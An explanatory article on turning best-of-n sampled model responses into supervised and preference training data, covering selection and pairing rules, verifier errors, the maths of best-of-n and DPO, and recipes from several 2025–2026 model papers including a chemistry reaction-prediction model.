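# Building supervised and preference training data from the best and worst of n sampled responses

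## How sampled responses become training examples

Developers can train a language model on text it has written. They sample several responses to each prompt, score them, and use the scores to select responses for fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained model. The best responses can serve as examples to imitate, and fine-tuning on them makes similar text more probable. The best and worst responses to a prompt can also form a preference pair, which is used to train the model to favour the better one.

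Developers use this method mostly because it saves money. Experts write worked solutions slowly, while a model can attempt the same problem a hundred times for little money, and checking an attempt is often easier than writing a good one. The method is also simpler than reinforcement learning, in which a model generates responses, receives scores and updates in one continuous loop, because sampling finishes before training begins. *RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) points out that a developer therefore needs only one model in memory at a time, compared with four for PPO, which was then the standard reinforcement-learning algorithm for language models.

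### From prompts to a scored set

Developers first choose the prompts. Lambert writes in *Rejection Sampling*, a chapter of a textbook on training with human feedback, that the simplest option is to reuse the prompts from an earlier round of fine-tuning, though this can cause some overfitting. The model then generates n rollouts for each prompt, where n is the sampling width. A rollout is one complete response or, if the model is an agent using tools, one complete run. Without randomness, all n rollouts would be identical, so developers raise the temperature, which controls how often the model picks a next token (a word or part of one) other than the most likely one.

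A verifier then scores every rollout. The verifier can be an exact checker that compares a final answer with a known one, a test suite for code, a reward model, or a second language model acting as judge. A reward model is a neural network that learns from comparisons between responses to give a single response a numerical quality score. Exact checkers usually return only a pass or a fail.

Developers select training examples from the scored responses and fine-tune the model on them, which completes one round. Many then sample again from the improved model, so that the next batch is on-policy, meaning it comes from the model in training or a very recent version of it. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on its Llama 3 models, describes such a cycle, in which the latest chat model typically generates 10 to 30 outputs per prompt and a reward model selects the best.

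The practice grew out of work on school mathematics. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) sampled 100 solutions to each test question and used a trained verifier to pick one, but never trained the generator on the chosen solutions. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) added that step by fine-tuning a model on its own written reasoning wherever it had reached the right answer, then repeating the process. In 2023, Dong and colleagues kept the highest-reward response to each prompt, and Meta did the same for its *Llama 2* chat models. *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) kept every distinct correct solution out of 100 and called this rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT). *Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) ran several rounds of sampling,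 pass-or-fail filtering and training on Google's PaLM 2 models and called the procedure ReST-EM.

### Eight rollouts and the ways to choose among them

Suppose a prompt asks how many minutes a train journey takes if the train leaves at 14:35 and arrives at 17:10. The answer is 155. A model writes eight rollouts, a reward model rates each between 0 and 1, and an exact checker compares each rollout's final number with 155. All the figures are invented.

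| Rollout | Reward | Final answer | What it looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.91 | 155 | clear, correct working |
| B | 0.84 | 155 | correct but wordy |
| C | 0.78 | 165 | neat layout, one slip |
| D | 0.66 | 155 | two slips that cancel out |
| E | 0.52 | 275 | subtracts 1435 from 1710 |
| F | 0.47 | 155 | the number alone, no working |
| G | 0.30 | 215 | counts an hour too many |
| H | 0.12 | none | breaks off halfway |

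The common rules pick very different training data from these eight.

| Rule | What enters the dataset |
|---|---|
| Top one (best-of-n) | A |
| Top k, with k = 3 | A, B, C |
| All above a threshold of 0.6 | A, B, C, D |
| All that the exact checker accepts | A, B, D, F |
| Top k over the whole dataset | A and B if the overall cut falls at 0.80; nothing if it falls above 0.91 |
| Max-min pairing | A chosen, H rejected |
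| Best against a random other | A chosen, any one of B to H rejected |
| Correct against incorrect | one of A, B, D, F chosen; one of C, E, G, H rejected |

Keeping only the top response works well here. Keeping the top three, or everything above 0.6, brings in C, which earned a high reward for its tidy layout despite its wrong total. The exact checker rejects C but accepts D, because it compares only the last number. D is a false positive, a bad rollout that the verifier accepts. Cobbe and colleagues had the same problem because their correctness labels depended only on the final answer, so some solutions with flawed reasoning counted as correct.

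With a threshold, the amount of data also varies from prompt to prompt. An easy question might contribute all eight rollouts and a hard one none, which tilts the dataset towards questions the model can already answer. ReST, the forerunner of ReST-EM, trained in several passes and raised the threshold at each. Singh and colleagues observe that raising the threshold has no effect with pass-or-fail scores, since every threshold between 0 and 1 keeps the same rollouts.

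Many of the correct responses to a question can be near-copies of each other. When Yuan and colleagues sampled 100 solutions per question from a 7-billion-parameter model, an average of 53.3 were correct, but only 5.25 of those were distinct, counting two solutions as the same if they used the same equations in the same order. Training on only the distinct solutions took much less time than training on all the correct ones and gave similar accuracy, slightly better for three of four models.

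Ranking responses across the whole dataset assumes that scores are comparable between prompts. In Lambert's example, which has five prompts and four responses to each, choosing the best response per prompt gives one training example for every prompt. Choosing the five highest scores overall gives two responses to the third prompt and none to the fifth, whose best score is 0.6. Reward models learn from comparisons between responses to the same prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that adding any fixed amount to all the scores for one prompt leaves the predicted preferences unchanged, so these comparisons can't establish whether a 0.7 on one prompt means the same as a 0.7 on another. Dong and colleagues rank within each prompt partly for this reason.

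The pairing rules differ in how strong a contrast they produce. Max-min pairing sets A against H, with a margin (the difference in score between chosen and rejected) of 0.79. Much of the difference between those two is that H never finishes, and a model that nearly always finishes has little to learn from that. With large n the rule can fail outright. Pairing A with a random other response gives an average margin of 0.38 here, but one time in seven the other response is B, which is also correct. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) calls these two schemes Best-vs-Worst and Best-vs-Random. Pairing correct with incorrect responses offers sixteen combinations, some of which reverse the reward model's ranking. For instance, F over C favours a bare right answer over a neat wrong one that scored 0.31 higher.

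With a pass-or-fail checker, a pair needs at least one success and one failure among the n rollouts. If the model solves a prompt with probability p, the chance of getting both is 1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ. At n = 8, this is 57 per cent whether the model solves the prompt one time in ten or nine times in ten, and at n = 16 it rises to 81 per cent. The easier prompt almost always yields a success to imitate, but often yields no failure to pair with it.

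These rules help only if the scores are informative. As a simple control, Lambert suggests training a second model on rollouts picked at random from the same pool. If the model trained on reward-selected data does no better than this one, either the reward model or the pool of samples is giving no useful signal on those prompts.

Much of the literature calls all of this rejection sampling. In statistics, the term refers more narrowly to sampling from a difficult distribution by drawing from an easier one and accepting each draw with a calculated probability. In papers on language models, it mostly means plain filtering. *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) is an exception. Its method, RSO, accepts a response with probability exp((r − R)/β), where r is the response's reward, R is the highest reward among the candidates not yet accepted,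 and β is a positive number that developers set higher when they trust the reward model less.

With β = 0.5, rollout A would certainly pass the first round, while C would pass with probability 0.77 and H with probability 0.21. With β = 0.1, C's probability drops to 0.27 and H's to almost zero. As β approaches zero, only the top response survives, as in the ordinary filter. Liu and colleagues argue that the ordinary filter relies too heavily on the reward model and does nothing to keep the selection near the original model. They drew 64 candidates per prompt, kept 8 and built preference pairs from those. In tests on summarisation and dialogue, their method beat training directly on an existing set of human preferences, whether the judge was a reward model, a language model or human raters.

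### Imitating winners and learning from pairs

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of a given response token by token. For a prompt x and a kept response with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the loss, which is the quantity that training drives down, is

SFT loss = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here p is the probability that the model assigns to token number t, given the prompt and all the tokens before it. Σ sums the terms over all tokens, and log is the natural logarithm. A token with probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one with probability 0.9 adds 0.11. Training lowers the average of this sum over the dataset. The formula doesn't include the verifier's score, so every rollout in the dataset counts equally. Rollout D, whose errors cancel out, counts as much as A.

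Best-of-n selection followed by SFT uses one of the eight rollouts above and discards the other seven. Zelikman and colleagues describe their method as multiplying each solution's contribution to the update by one if its answer is right and by zero if it is wrong. A problem on which every attempt fails therefore contributes nothing to training, and they found that their loop eventually stopped solving new problems. As a remedy, they showed the model the correct answer, asked for reasoning that led to it, and removed the hint before training. When Singh and colleagues tried this in preliminary experiments, they got substantially more solutions with a right answer but wrong reasoning.

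Incorrect solutions can also be used to train a verifier. *V-STaR* (2024) labels the sampled solutions correct or incorrect and trains a verifier on preference pairs built from both kinds. The survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) reports that this improves test accuracy by 4 to 17 per cent on common code and mathematics benchmarks.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the generating model directly on pairs of responses. It starts from the Bradley–Terry model, a 1950s formula for paired comparisons, in which response 1 beats response 2 with probability σ(r₁ − r₂). Here r₁ and r₂ are the responses' rewards, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Rafailov and colleagues combine this with the usual objective of training from human feedback, which is to maximize the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from a reference model.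 KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another.

The distribution that best meets this aim has a known form. It is the reference probability q times exp(r/β), rescaled so that everything sums to one. Solving that expression for r gives β log(p/q), where p is the new probability, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The extra term cancels in the difference r₁ − r₂, and what remains is a loss that needs no reward model during training:

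DPO loss = − log σ( β log[ p(y⁺|x) / q(y⁺|x) ] − β log[ p(y⁻|x) / q(y⁻|x) ] )

The chosen response is y⁺ and the rejected one is y⁻. p is the probability under the model being trained, and q is the probability under a frozen reference, usually a copy of the model from before this training. The constant β controls how close the trained model stays to the reference, with a smaller β allowing more movement. At the start of training, p equals q, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. Suppose training on the pair A and H raises the log-probability of A by 2 and lowers that of H by 3. With β = 0.1, the expression inside σ is then 0.5 and the loss falls to 0.47. Each update raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with larger changes for pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order.

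A preference pair gives the model a specific response to move away from, one that it produced itself and that is marked as worse than another. SFT makes other responses less probable only because probabilities must sum to one, so good alternatives become less likely along with bad ones. However, DPO ignores the size of the margin between the paired responses, treating a gap of 0.79 the same as a gap of 0.02.

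Training on pairs can make the chosen response less likely, because the DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. If A's log-probability fell by 2 and H's by 7, the loss would be the same 0.47, but the lost probability would have gone to responses that nobody scored. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, encountered this problem when they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on the best and worst of eight responses. Using a pair loss alone tended to shift probability to very long responses, while SFT on the winners alone barely improved the model.

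BoNBoN, the method Gui and colleagues propose, adds the two losses together. The SFT term keeps the best response's probability from falling. The pair term sets a target, derived from n, for how much the log-probability gap between the best and worst responses should grow relative to the starting model. For n = 8, the target is about 18. DPO models that reached a comparable win rate had much larger side effects, in some cases nearly doubling the average response length.

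### What selection does to the distribution

Even before any training, picking the best of n defines a new distribution over responses, namely that of the winner. Let F(y) be the probability that a fresh response from the base model scores no higher than y, and let F⁻(y) be the probability that it scores strictly lower. The winner scores no higher than y only when all n responses do, which happens with probability F(y)ⁿ. Subtracting the cases in which all n fall strictly below y leaves the probability that y itself wins:

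P(y wins) = F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves this for scores without ties. Pukdee and colleagues give the corresponding formula for the worst of n, (1 − F⁻(y))ⁿ − (1 − F(y))ⁿ.

If a response that the base model writes 1 per cent of the time has the highest score of all, it is selected 7.7 per cent of the time at n = 8 and 87 per cent of the time at n = 200. If it sits in the middle of the ranking, it is selected only about 0.06 per cent of the time at n = 8. For long texts, where any single response is extremely improbable, the formula simplifies to the base probability times nF(y)ⁿ⁻¹, as stated in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026). Best-of-n can therefore make a rare good response at most n times as likely, and it cannot produce one that the base model never writes.

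For years, papers gave the KL divergence between the best-of-n distribution and the base model as exactly log n − (n − 1)/n. Beirami and colleagues showed that this formula is only an upper bound. It is close to the true value when the same response is unlikely to appear twice among the n samples, but can be far too high otherwise. With two equally likely responses, one better than the other, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. For a prompt such as "What is the capital of France?", the formula is too high at n = 20. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, extended the bound to a wider class of models, including those with continuous outputs.

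The formula is misleading for pass-or-fail checkers. When training uses every response the checker accepts, the target is the base model's own distribution restricted to accepted responses. A result of Beirami and colleagues for sampling until a response clears a threshold gives the target's divergence from the base model as log(1/p), where p is the solve rate. This is 0.69 for a prompt the model solves half the time and 3.0 for one it solves one time in twenty, regardless of the number of samples n. More samples provide more training examples and produce accepted responses for more of the hard prompts, but they do not change the target for any one prompt.

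For graded scores, the gain from increasing n shrinks quickly. The last column below shows the average score of the best of n responses, in standard deviations above the mean, if scores are normally distributed.

| n | Upper bound on KL divergence | Highest possible win rate | Expected best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 80.0% | 1.0 |
| 8 | 1.20 | 88.9% | 1.4 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94.1% | 1.8 |
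| 100 | 3.62 | 99.0% | 2.5 |
| 200 | 4.30 | 99.5% | 2.7 |

Going from 4 samples to 16 quadruples the compute used for generation and raises the expected best score by about 0.7 standard deviations. Going from 16 to 200 multiplies the compute by 12.5 and raises the expected best score by about 1.0 more. In max-min pairs, the expected gap between the two scores grows by twice as much, because the worst score falls as fast as the best one rises.

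Yuan and colleagues also saw diminishing returns in the variety of their data. Doubling the samples per question from 50 to 100 raised the number of distinct solutions per question only from 3.94 to 5.25. Their 33-billion-parameter model got 88.7 out of 100 answers right but produced only 2.78 distinct solutions per question, and training on them brought no improvement over ordinary SFT. Cobbe and colleagues found that accuracy declined beyond 400 samples, probably because the search began to find wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly.

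The win rate in the table is the share of comparisons in which the selected response outscores a single ordinary response from the base model. It can be at most n/(n + 1), because each of the n + 1 independent responses is equally likely to be the best, and the selected response is chosen from n of them. Ties can only lower the win rate.

Gui and colleagues asked whether another distribution could achieve a higher win rate than best-of-n at the same KL divergence from the base model. The optimal distribution multiplies each base probability by exp(cF(y)) and rescales, with the constant c set by the allowed divergence. Best-of-n multiplies by nF(y)ⁿ⁻¹ instead. Their win rates are nearly the same, with the largest gap, at n = 2, under one percentage point.

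The result holds only for the scorer's own ranking. The proof uses one reward function both to select a response and to judge whether it wins, and the experiments use a single reward model for both. A human judge might well disagree with that ranking. If a batch lacked rollouts A and B, the reward model would select C, with its wrong total of 165, and count it as a win over every correct answer in the batch. Where a verifier's score rises with length, best-of-n is a nearly optimal way of making responses longer. A low KL divergence offers little protection against this, since Gui and colleagues found large changes in response length that their KL estimates did not reflect.

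## How model developers build these datasets

Five recipes from 2025 and 2026 show how much developers vary the basic procedure. Two produce preference pairs. *LLM-jp-4* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) describes two Japanese language models that learn from the best and worst of four responses. *Olmo 3* (2025), a paper on the Allen Institute for AI's open models, takes chosen and rejected responses from two different models. The other three produce supervised examples. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) covers a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *Zephyrus-R1* (Yu, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent that writes weather reports, and *ActICL* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) trains one that looks up worked examples before it answers a question about images.

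| | LLM-jp-4 | Olmo 3 (thinking model) | DeepSeek-R1 | Zephyrus-R1 | ActICL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of rollouts | the model in training | Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B | a reinforcement-learning checkpoint | the model in training | the model in training |
| n | 4 | 1 from each model | several | 8 | 4 per task set-up |
| Verifier | language model as judge | none | rules or a judge, with a known answer | answer checker | each task's own metric |
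| Selection | highest against lowest | stronger model's response chosen | correct responses | at most 2 correct per question | at most 2 correct per query |
| Other filters | minimum score, margin, length ratio | topic and model identity | readability | tool use, format | valid tool calls, budgets, quotas |
| Size | 154,561 and 144,131 pairs | 200,000 pairs | about 600,000 examples, plus 200,000 others | at most 1,420 examples per model | 4,000 examples per model |

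The sample counts of four and eight per prompt are lower than Llama 3's 10 to 30. Compute is probably one reason, since models that reason at length before answering write far more text per rollout.

### Highest against lowest, with conditions

LLM-jp-4 comes in versions with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters. Both go through SFT and then DPO, with no reinforcement learning. For the DPO stage, the developers drew most prompts at random from the SFT data and sampled four responses to each from the SFT model. They built a separate dataset for each version, so each model learns from its own responses. As the judge, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b rated most responses from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, and responses to a set of safety prompts from 1 to 5 for safety. The developers then used max-min pairing to select the chosen and rejected responses.

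The four responses get whole-number scores, so ties are common. If several responses share the top score, the recipe uses one of them, selected at random. If several share the bottom score, it uses up to two, each paired with the same chosen response. Scores of 9, 9, 4 and 4 give two pairs, while 9, 7, 6 and 4 give one. Allowing a second pair yields more data from the same samples but doubles the weight of prompts on which the model failed more than once.

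A helpfulness pair must also have a top score of at least 7 and a margin of at least 2. The margin rule guards against noise, because a judge could easily give the same response a 7 on one reading and an 8 on another. DPO does not use the size of the margin, so it matters only at this step of the recipe. The minimum score stops the model from learning to imitate a response that is only less bad than the others. Scores of 5, 4, 2 and 2 have a wide enough margin but produce no pair, because the top score is below 7.

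For safety pairs, the top score must be at least 4 and the margin at least 1. A 3 on the judge's scale means the response is safe but not useful, or has some other serious flaw, so the minimum keeps unhelpful refusals from becoming chosen responses. The small margin also allows pairs scored 5 and 4, which teach the model nothing about safety because a 4 means the response has no safety violation.

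The margin rule also removes prompts that the model answers consistently, whether well or badly. For the 8-billion-parameter model, one source of Japanese mathematics problems supplied 2,251 pairs at low reasoning effort, 1,200 at medium and 478 at high. The count may have fallen because longer reasoning makes the four answers agree more often, although a limit of about 64,000 tokens per sequence may also have removed some pairs.

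The developers drop any pair in which one final answer is more than 1.5 times as long as the other. This removes the largest length differences but doesn't control their direction. If every chosen answer were 1.4 times as long as its rejected partner, all the pairs would pass and the model would still learn to write more. However, the developers deliberately favor concision in the judge's scoring by instructing it to lower the score for repetition and filler but not to penalize short reasoning. The same judge filtered the SFT data, much of which it had written itself, so any stylistic bias it has could affect both stages.

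Liu, Kawahara and colleagues clearly describe how to do max-min pairing, but they don't isolate the effect of DPO, so their paper provides no evidence on how much the pairing helps. Their 8-billion-parameter model averages 0.590 on a set of Japanese benchmarks, compared with 0.307 for the best model of the previous generation, but the pre-training data, architecture and SFT data also changed.

### Pairs from a stronger and a weaker model

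The Olmo 3 developers first trained their thinking model, which reasons before answering, with SFT on about 2.3 million examples. Further SFT on responses from Alibaba's Qwen3 32B made the model worse, so they switched to preference pairs. They used Qwen3 32B's responses as the chosen half of each pair and took the rejected half from Qwen3 0.6B, which has about one-fiftieth as many parameters.

Each model writes one response per prompt, and no verifier compares the responses. The developers filter out irrelevant topics from the chosen responses, along with text in which the model identifies itself as someone else's product. They leave the rejected responses unfiltered, reasoning that mistakes in them may make the contrast more useful.

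This approach follows the delta learning hypothesis, which holds that the value of a preference pair depends mainly on the difference in quality between its two responses, and much less on how good either one is. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) tested this by training an 8-billion-parameter model on pairs from two smaller Qwen models, with 3 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, always labelling the larger model's response as chosen. Replacing these labels with GPT-4o's judgements gave similar results, except on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2. An OLMo 2 model trained on pairs made the same way scored 0.2 points higher on average than one trained on the original OLMo 2 preference data, which took much stronger models to produce.

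If the hypothesis is right, LLM-jp-4's minimum score discards useful pairs, because a model could still learn from a response rated 5 when it is paired with one rated 2. The two recipes have never been compared on this point, and the answer may depend on whether the loss raises the chosen response's probability or only widens the gap between the chosen and rejected responses' probabilities.

Unlike LLM-jp-4, *Olmo 3* reports scores from before and after DPO. For the 7-billion-parameter thinking model, 11 of 17 benchmark scores rose and 6 fell, with each score averaged over three runs. The score rose from 57.6 to 62.7 on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and from 67.8 to 75.1 on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench. Scores fell by about two points on MATH, an easier mathematics benchmark, and on two tests of following precise instructions. DPO therefore improved most of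 the scores using responses that were no longer useful for imitation.

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, object that two fixed models differ in more than quality. Suppose the stronger model uses some formatting feature with probability p₁ and the weaker one uses it with probability p₂, where p₁ is the larger. Someone who sees only this feature could guess that the response with it is the chosen one, and toss a coin when both or neither have it. The guess is right with probability

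p₁(1 − p₂) + ½[p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)] = ½ + ½(p₁ − p₂)

When a stronger model writes every chosen response and a weaker model writes every rejected one, formatting alone can often reveal which is which. If the stronger model uses bold text in 80 per cent of its responses and the weaker one in 30 per cent, guessing that the response with bold text is the chosen one, and picking at random when both or neither have it, is right 75 per cent of the time. Adding more prompts doesn't help, because the same two models write every pair. DPO can then lower its loss by training the model to use bold text.

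Their data contain such shortcuts. In pairs from Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 0.6B, the chosen response was longer 82 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent in a dataset built from many models and ranked by a judge. Pairs from two OLMo 2 models had almost no length gap, but on school mathematics problems a simple classifier that used only formatting still ranked a random chosen response above a random rejected one 83 per cent of the time, and every time for another pair of models.

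Training on the judged multi-model dataset raised a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model's average by 4.8 percentage points. Datasets with the same prompts but responses from a single pair of models lowered it by a mean of 0.1 points across several such pairs. Drawing responses from nine models without a judge improved the average for three of four trained models, but the results were well below those from judged data.

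These experiments don't refute the Olmo 3 recipe. Curci and colleagues switched off the models' reasoning when generating responses, while Olmo 3's pairs include it. They also didn't directly test whether removing the formatting differences would restore performance. Olmo 3's developers also had a practical reason for using two models, since few openly available models showed their reasoning. For their non-thinking models, they found that adding judged pairs from a wider pool improved results further.

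Best-and-worst pairs from a single model avoid this problem. Both responses come from the same distribution, so p₁ equals p₂ before selection. Any difference in style between the chosen and rejected sets must come from selection, either because the verifier rewards that style or because better answers tend to have it. The quality of the data then depends on the verifier.

### Keeping correct responses at scale

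DeepSeek built only supervised data from sampled responses when it trained DeepSeek-R1. It first fine-tuned a base model on thousands of reasoning examples and then applied reinforcement learning. Once that stage had converged, DeepSeek sampled responses from the resulting model, fine-tuned on the correct ones, and ran a second stage of reinforcement learning. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), calls the DeepSeek-R1 paper the clearest documentation of how to train a reasoning model.

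*A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) reports a yield of about 600,000 reasoning examples. DeepSeek added about 200,000 examples of other kinds, such as writing, taken from the training data of its earlier model DeepSeek-V3 or generated by that model. Without these additions, the dataset would have covered only tasks with checkable answers.

For some of the reasoning problems, simple rules could check the final answer. For others, DeepSeek-V3 judged the response against a reference answer. The developers also removed correct responses whose reasoning mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code. They did this because DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an earlier model trained by reinforcement learning without the initial examples, often switched languages and was hard to read. A correctness check can't detect this, because a solution that switches between English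 and Chinese can still end in the right number.

The readability filter therefore adds a preference for reasoning that people can follow easily, which the correctness check doesn't test for. But it also discards some valid solutions, and if hard problems tend to produce messier reasoning, it removes hard problems more often than easy ones.

### Caps, tie-breaks and format rules

Keeping every correct response gives easy questions more weight in the dataset, and a cap on the number kept per question reduces this imbalance. With eight rollouts per question and no cap, a question that the model solves 90 per cent of the time yields 7.2 correct responses on average, while one it solves 10 per cent of the time yields 0.8, so the easy question gets nine times the weight. If the developer keeps at most two correct responses per question, the averages become 2.0 and 0.76, and the ratio falls to 2.6.

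Yu and colleagues use this cap for that reason. Before training their agent to write weather reports, they taught it to answer questions with checkable answers, such as the lowest surface temperature in Antarctica. They sampled eight rollouts per question from Qwen models with 4 billion and 27 billion parameters. The smaller model produced 1,801 fully correct rollouts that used the required tool (31.7 per cent of the total), and the larger one produced 3,125 (55.0 per cent). Those percentages imply 710 questions, so a cap of two per question leaves at most 1,420 examples per model. Developers with larger budgets can keep more responses per prompt. Olmo 3's SFT data include up to 16 responses to the same coding prompt.

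When there are more correct rollouts than the cap allows, Zephyrus-R1 keeps those with the fewest code errors, breaking ties by fewest turns and then by shortest length. The last two criteria favor brevity, which the answer checker doesn't reward. If all eight rollouts succeed without errors in the same number of turns, the rule becomes best-of-n selection with length as the score, and it keeps the two shortest. Assuming normally distributed lengths, these are on average 1.1 standard deviations shorter than a typical rollout.

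The preference for short, direct solutions applies only to questions where the model succeeds at least three times. On harder questions, every correct rollout enters the data, even if it is long or clumsy, so the agent is trained on short, direct solutions mostly for questions it already finds easy. A short solution uses less compute, but it may leave out a useful check.

The first criterion affects how the agent learns to handle mistakes. Zephyrus-R1 accepts a rollout in which the model makes a coding error and then fixes it, but if the same question has two error-free rollouts, it uses those instead. Most examples of recovery therefore come from harder questions. ActICL requires every tool call to be valid, so its supervised data contain no examples of recovering from a rejected call. The agent can learn to do that only in the reinforcement learning that follows.

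Both recipes also have rules about form. Zephyrus-R1 requires a machine-readable final answer and rejects a rollout if any turn contains neither code to run nor an answer, because the agent could otherwise learn to produce turns that have no effect. It also requires the agent to have called the tool that the question needs, which rules out lucky guesses. This last rule removed very little, since both models already used the right tool in more than 99 per cent of rollouts.

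ActICL's agent searches a bank of worked examples, keeps the ones it finds useful, and answers the query with those examples in its context. Li and colleagues built 20,000 task set-ups from about 10,000 queries, varying the example bank and the limits on tokens and tool calls, and ran the agent four times on each. A run qualifies if it stays within its limits and its answer gets full marks. The limits mildly favor shorter runs by removing the longest ones, but Li and colleagues don't rank the remaining runs by length.

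For each model, the developers keep only 4,000 of these 80,000 attempts, with at most two per query. They also set targets for each source of questions. The cap stops any single question from crowding out the rest, and the targets do the same for kinds of task that the agent finds easy.

Both papers measure the effects of this fine-tuning and of combining it with reinforcement learning (RL). The Zephyrus-R1 scores are accuracies on 125 held-out questions, and the ActICL scores are averages over three benchmarks.

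| Model | Before | Fine-tuning only | RL only | Fine-tuning, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyrus-R1, 4 billion | 0.394 | 0.498 | 0.572 | 0.521 |
| Zephyrus-R1, 27 billion | 0.648 | 0.675 | 0.687 | 0.708 |
| ActICL, 9 billion | 0.582 | 0.657 | 0.636 | 0.709 |

Fine-tuning on selected rollouts improved all three models. Doing it before reinforcement learning helped two of them, but the smallest Zephyrus-R1 model did worse than with reinforcement learning alone. The narrow selection may have reduced the variety of behaviour that reinforcement learning could build on, but the result could also be due to chance, because Yu and colleagues trained each version once and used the same 125 questions to pick the best checkpoints. They also compared only whole recipes, so we can't tell whether a cap of two works better than a cap of one or four, or whether preferring shorter rollouts helped.

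## An exact checker: the Resonance chemistry models

Resonance is a pair of models that predict what a chemical reaction will produce. Its developers at Stanford University trained each model with SFT on selected rollouts, then with DPO on pairs, and measured accuracy after every stage. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues, 2026) describes the work in enough detail to follow the data from the first sample to the final score.

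The task is to predict the main product of a reaction from its ingredients. Chemists can write a molecule as a string in a notation called SMILES, in which ethanol is CCO. OCC is also ethanol, so a chemistry program converts the predicted and recorded products to a standard form before comparing them. The reactions come from USPTO-50k, a dataset built from American patents, with 40,000 for training and 5,000 for testing. The check counts differences in salts, the three-dimensional arrangement of atoms and the position of mobile hydrogens as errors. Ignoring these differences would raise the smaller model's final score from 42.8 to 44.4 per cent. The check covers only the product, so a response with bad reasoning still passes if its final answer is correct.

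The smaller model started as Qwen3-8B, which predicted 1.2 per cent of products correctly. Eight worked examples in the prompt raised this only to about 2 per cent, and more than half of its valid answers copied the starting material. Selecting the best of its samples would have produced almost no training data, so the developers began with the open-weight model Kimi K3 as a teacher. They showed it all 40,000 training reactions with their products, asked it to explain each one briefly, and fine-tuned the smaller model on the resulting traces (the written reasoning followed by the answer).

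A teacher that is shown the product always ends with the right answer, but its reasoning can still get the chemistry wrong. In the one trace that Aneesh and colleagues print in full, the teacher names the wrong nitrogen atom as the one that reacts. Even so, the model's accuracy rose to 31.0 per cent, which was enough for it to start learning from its own outputs.

### From 320,000 samples to 47,492 examples

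The teacher-trained model wrote eight traces for each training reaction, or 320,000 traces. If it had matched its test accuracy, about 99,000 of them would have been correct. Only 53,183 (16.6 per cent) were correct, and 47,492 of those entered the training set.

Aneesh and colleagues attribute the low yield to the sampling settings. They ran the test at a temperature of 0.6 with a limit of 16,384 tokens, but drew the training samples at 0.9 with a limit of 1,024. A higher temperature gives more varied traces but more errors, and one wrong character in a SMILES string usually produces a different molecule or an invalid string. A trace that reaches the token limit before giving an answer counts as wrong. The developers also sampled with a longer system prompt than the model had seen in training, which may have reduced accuracy somewhat.

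They then dropped another 5,691 correct traces for being longer than 1,024 tokens, presumably because this second limit covers the prompt as well as the response. This removed about a tenth of the correct traces and left about 1,000 reactions with no usable examples.

The 47,492 examples cover 19,668 reactions, just under half of the training set. The model solved 51.8 per cent of reactions at least once in eight attempts. It would have solved 77 per cent if it had the same 16.6 per cent chance on every reaction, so its successes cluster on certain reactions, and those it never solved contribute no examples. The developers kept every usable correct trace, without a cap per reaction. This did little harm because the model got all eight attempts right on only 116 reactions.

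SFT on these traces raised accuracy to 38.9 per cent. For DPO, the developers sampled 16 traces per reaction from the improved model, and 28,747 reactions yielded both correct and incorrect traces. For each of these reactions, they chose a correct trace at random as the preferred response. They rejected the incorrect trace whose product was most similar to the recorded one, measured by the share of small substructures the two molecules have in common. This similarity score ranks the wrong answers, which a pass-or-fail checker can't do. It selects a near miss, whereas max-min pairing would select the worst response.

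### What each stage added

The table gives the smaller model's test accuracy in per cent, measured in three ways.

| Measurement | Before training | After teacher traces | After SFT on its own traces | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer per reaction | 1.2 | 31.0 | 38.9 | 42.8 |
| Mean of eight answers per reaction | – | 29.0 | 38.8 | 41.3 |
| One answer, stricter reading rule | 1.2 | 26.2 | 34.5 | 34.9 |

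In the main measurement, training the teacher-trained model on its own output added 11.8 points of accuracy. When the developers skipped SFT on the model's own traces and applied DPO directly to the teacher-trained model, accuracy rose to only 37.1 per cent, a gain about half as large. This shorter route had 26,661 preference pairs, so a shortage of pairs doesn't explain the difference. But it also involved less training and one fewer round of sampling, and a second round of DPO might have closed part of the gap.

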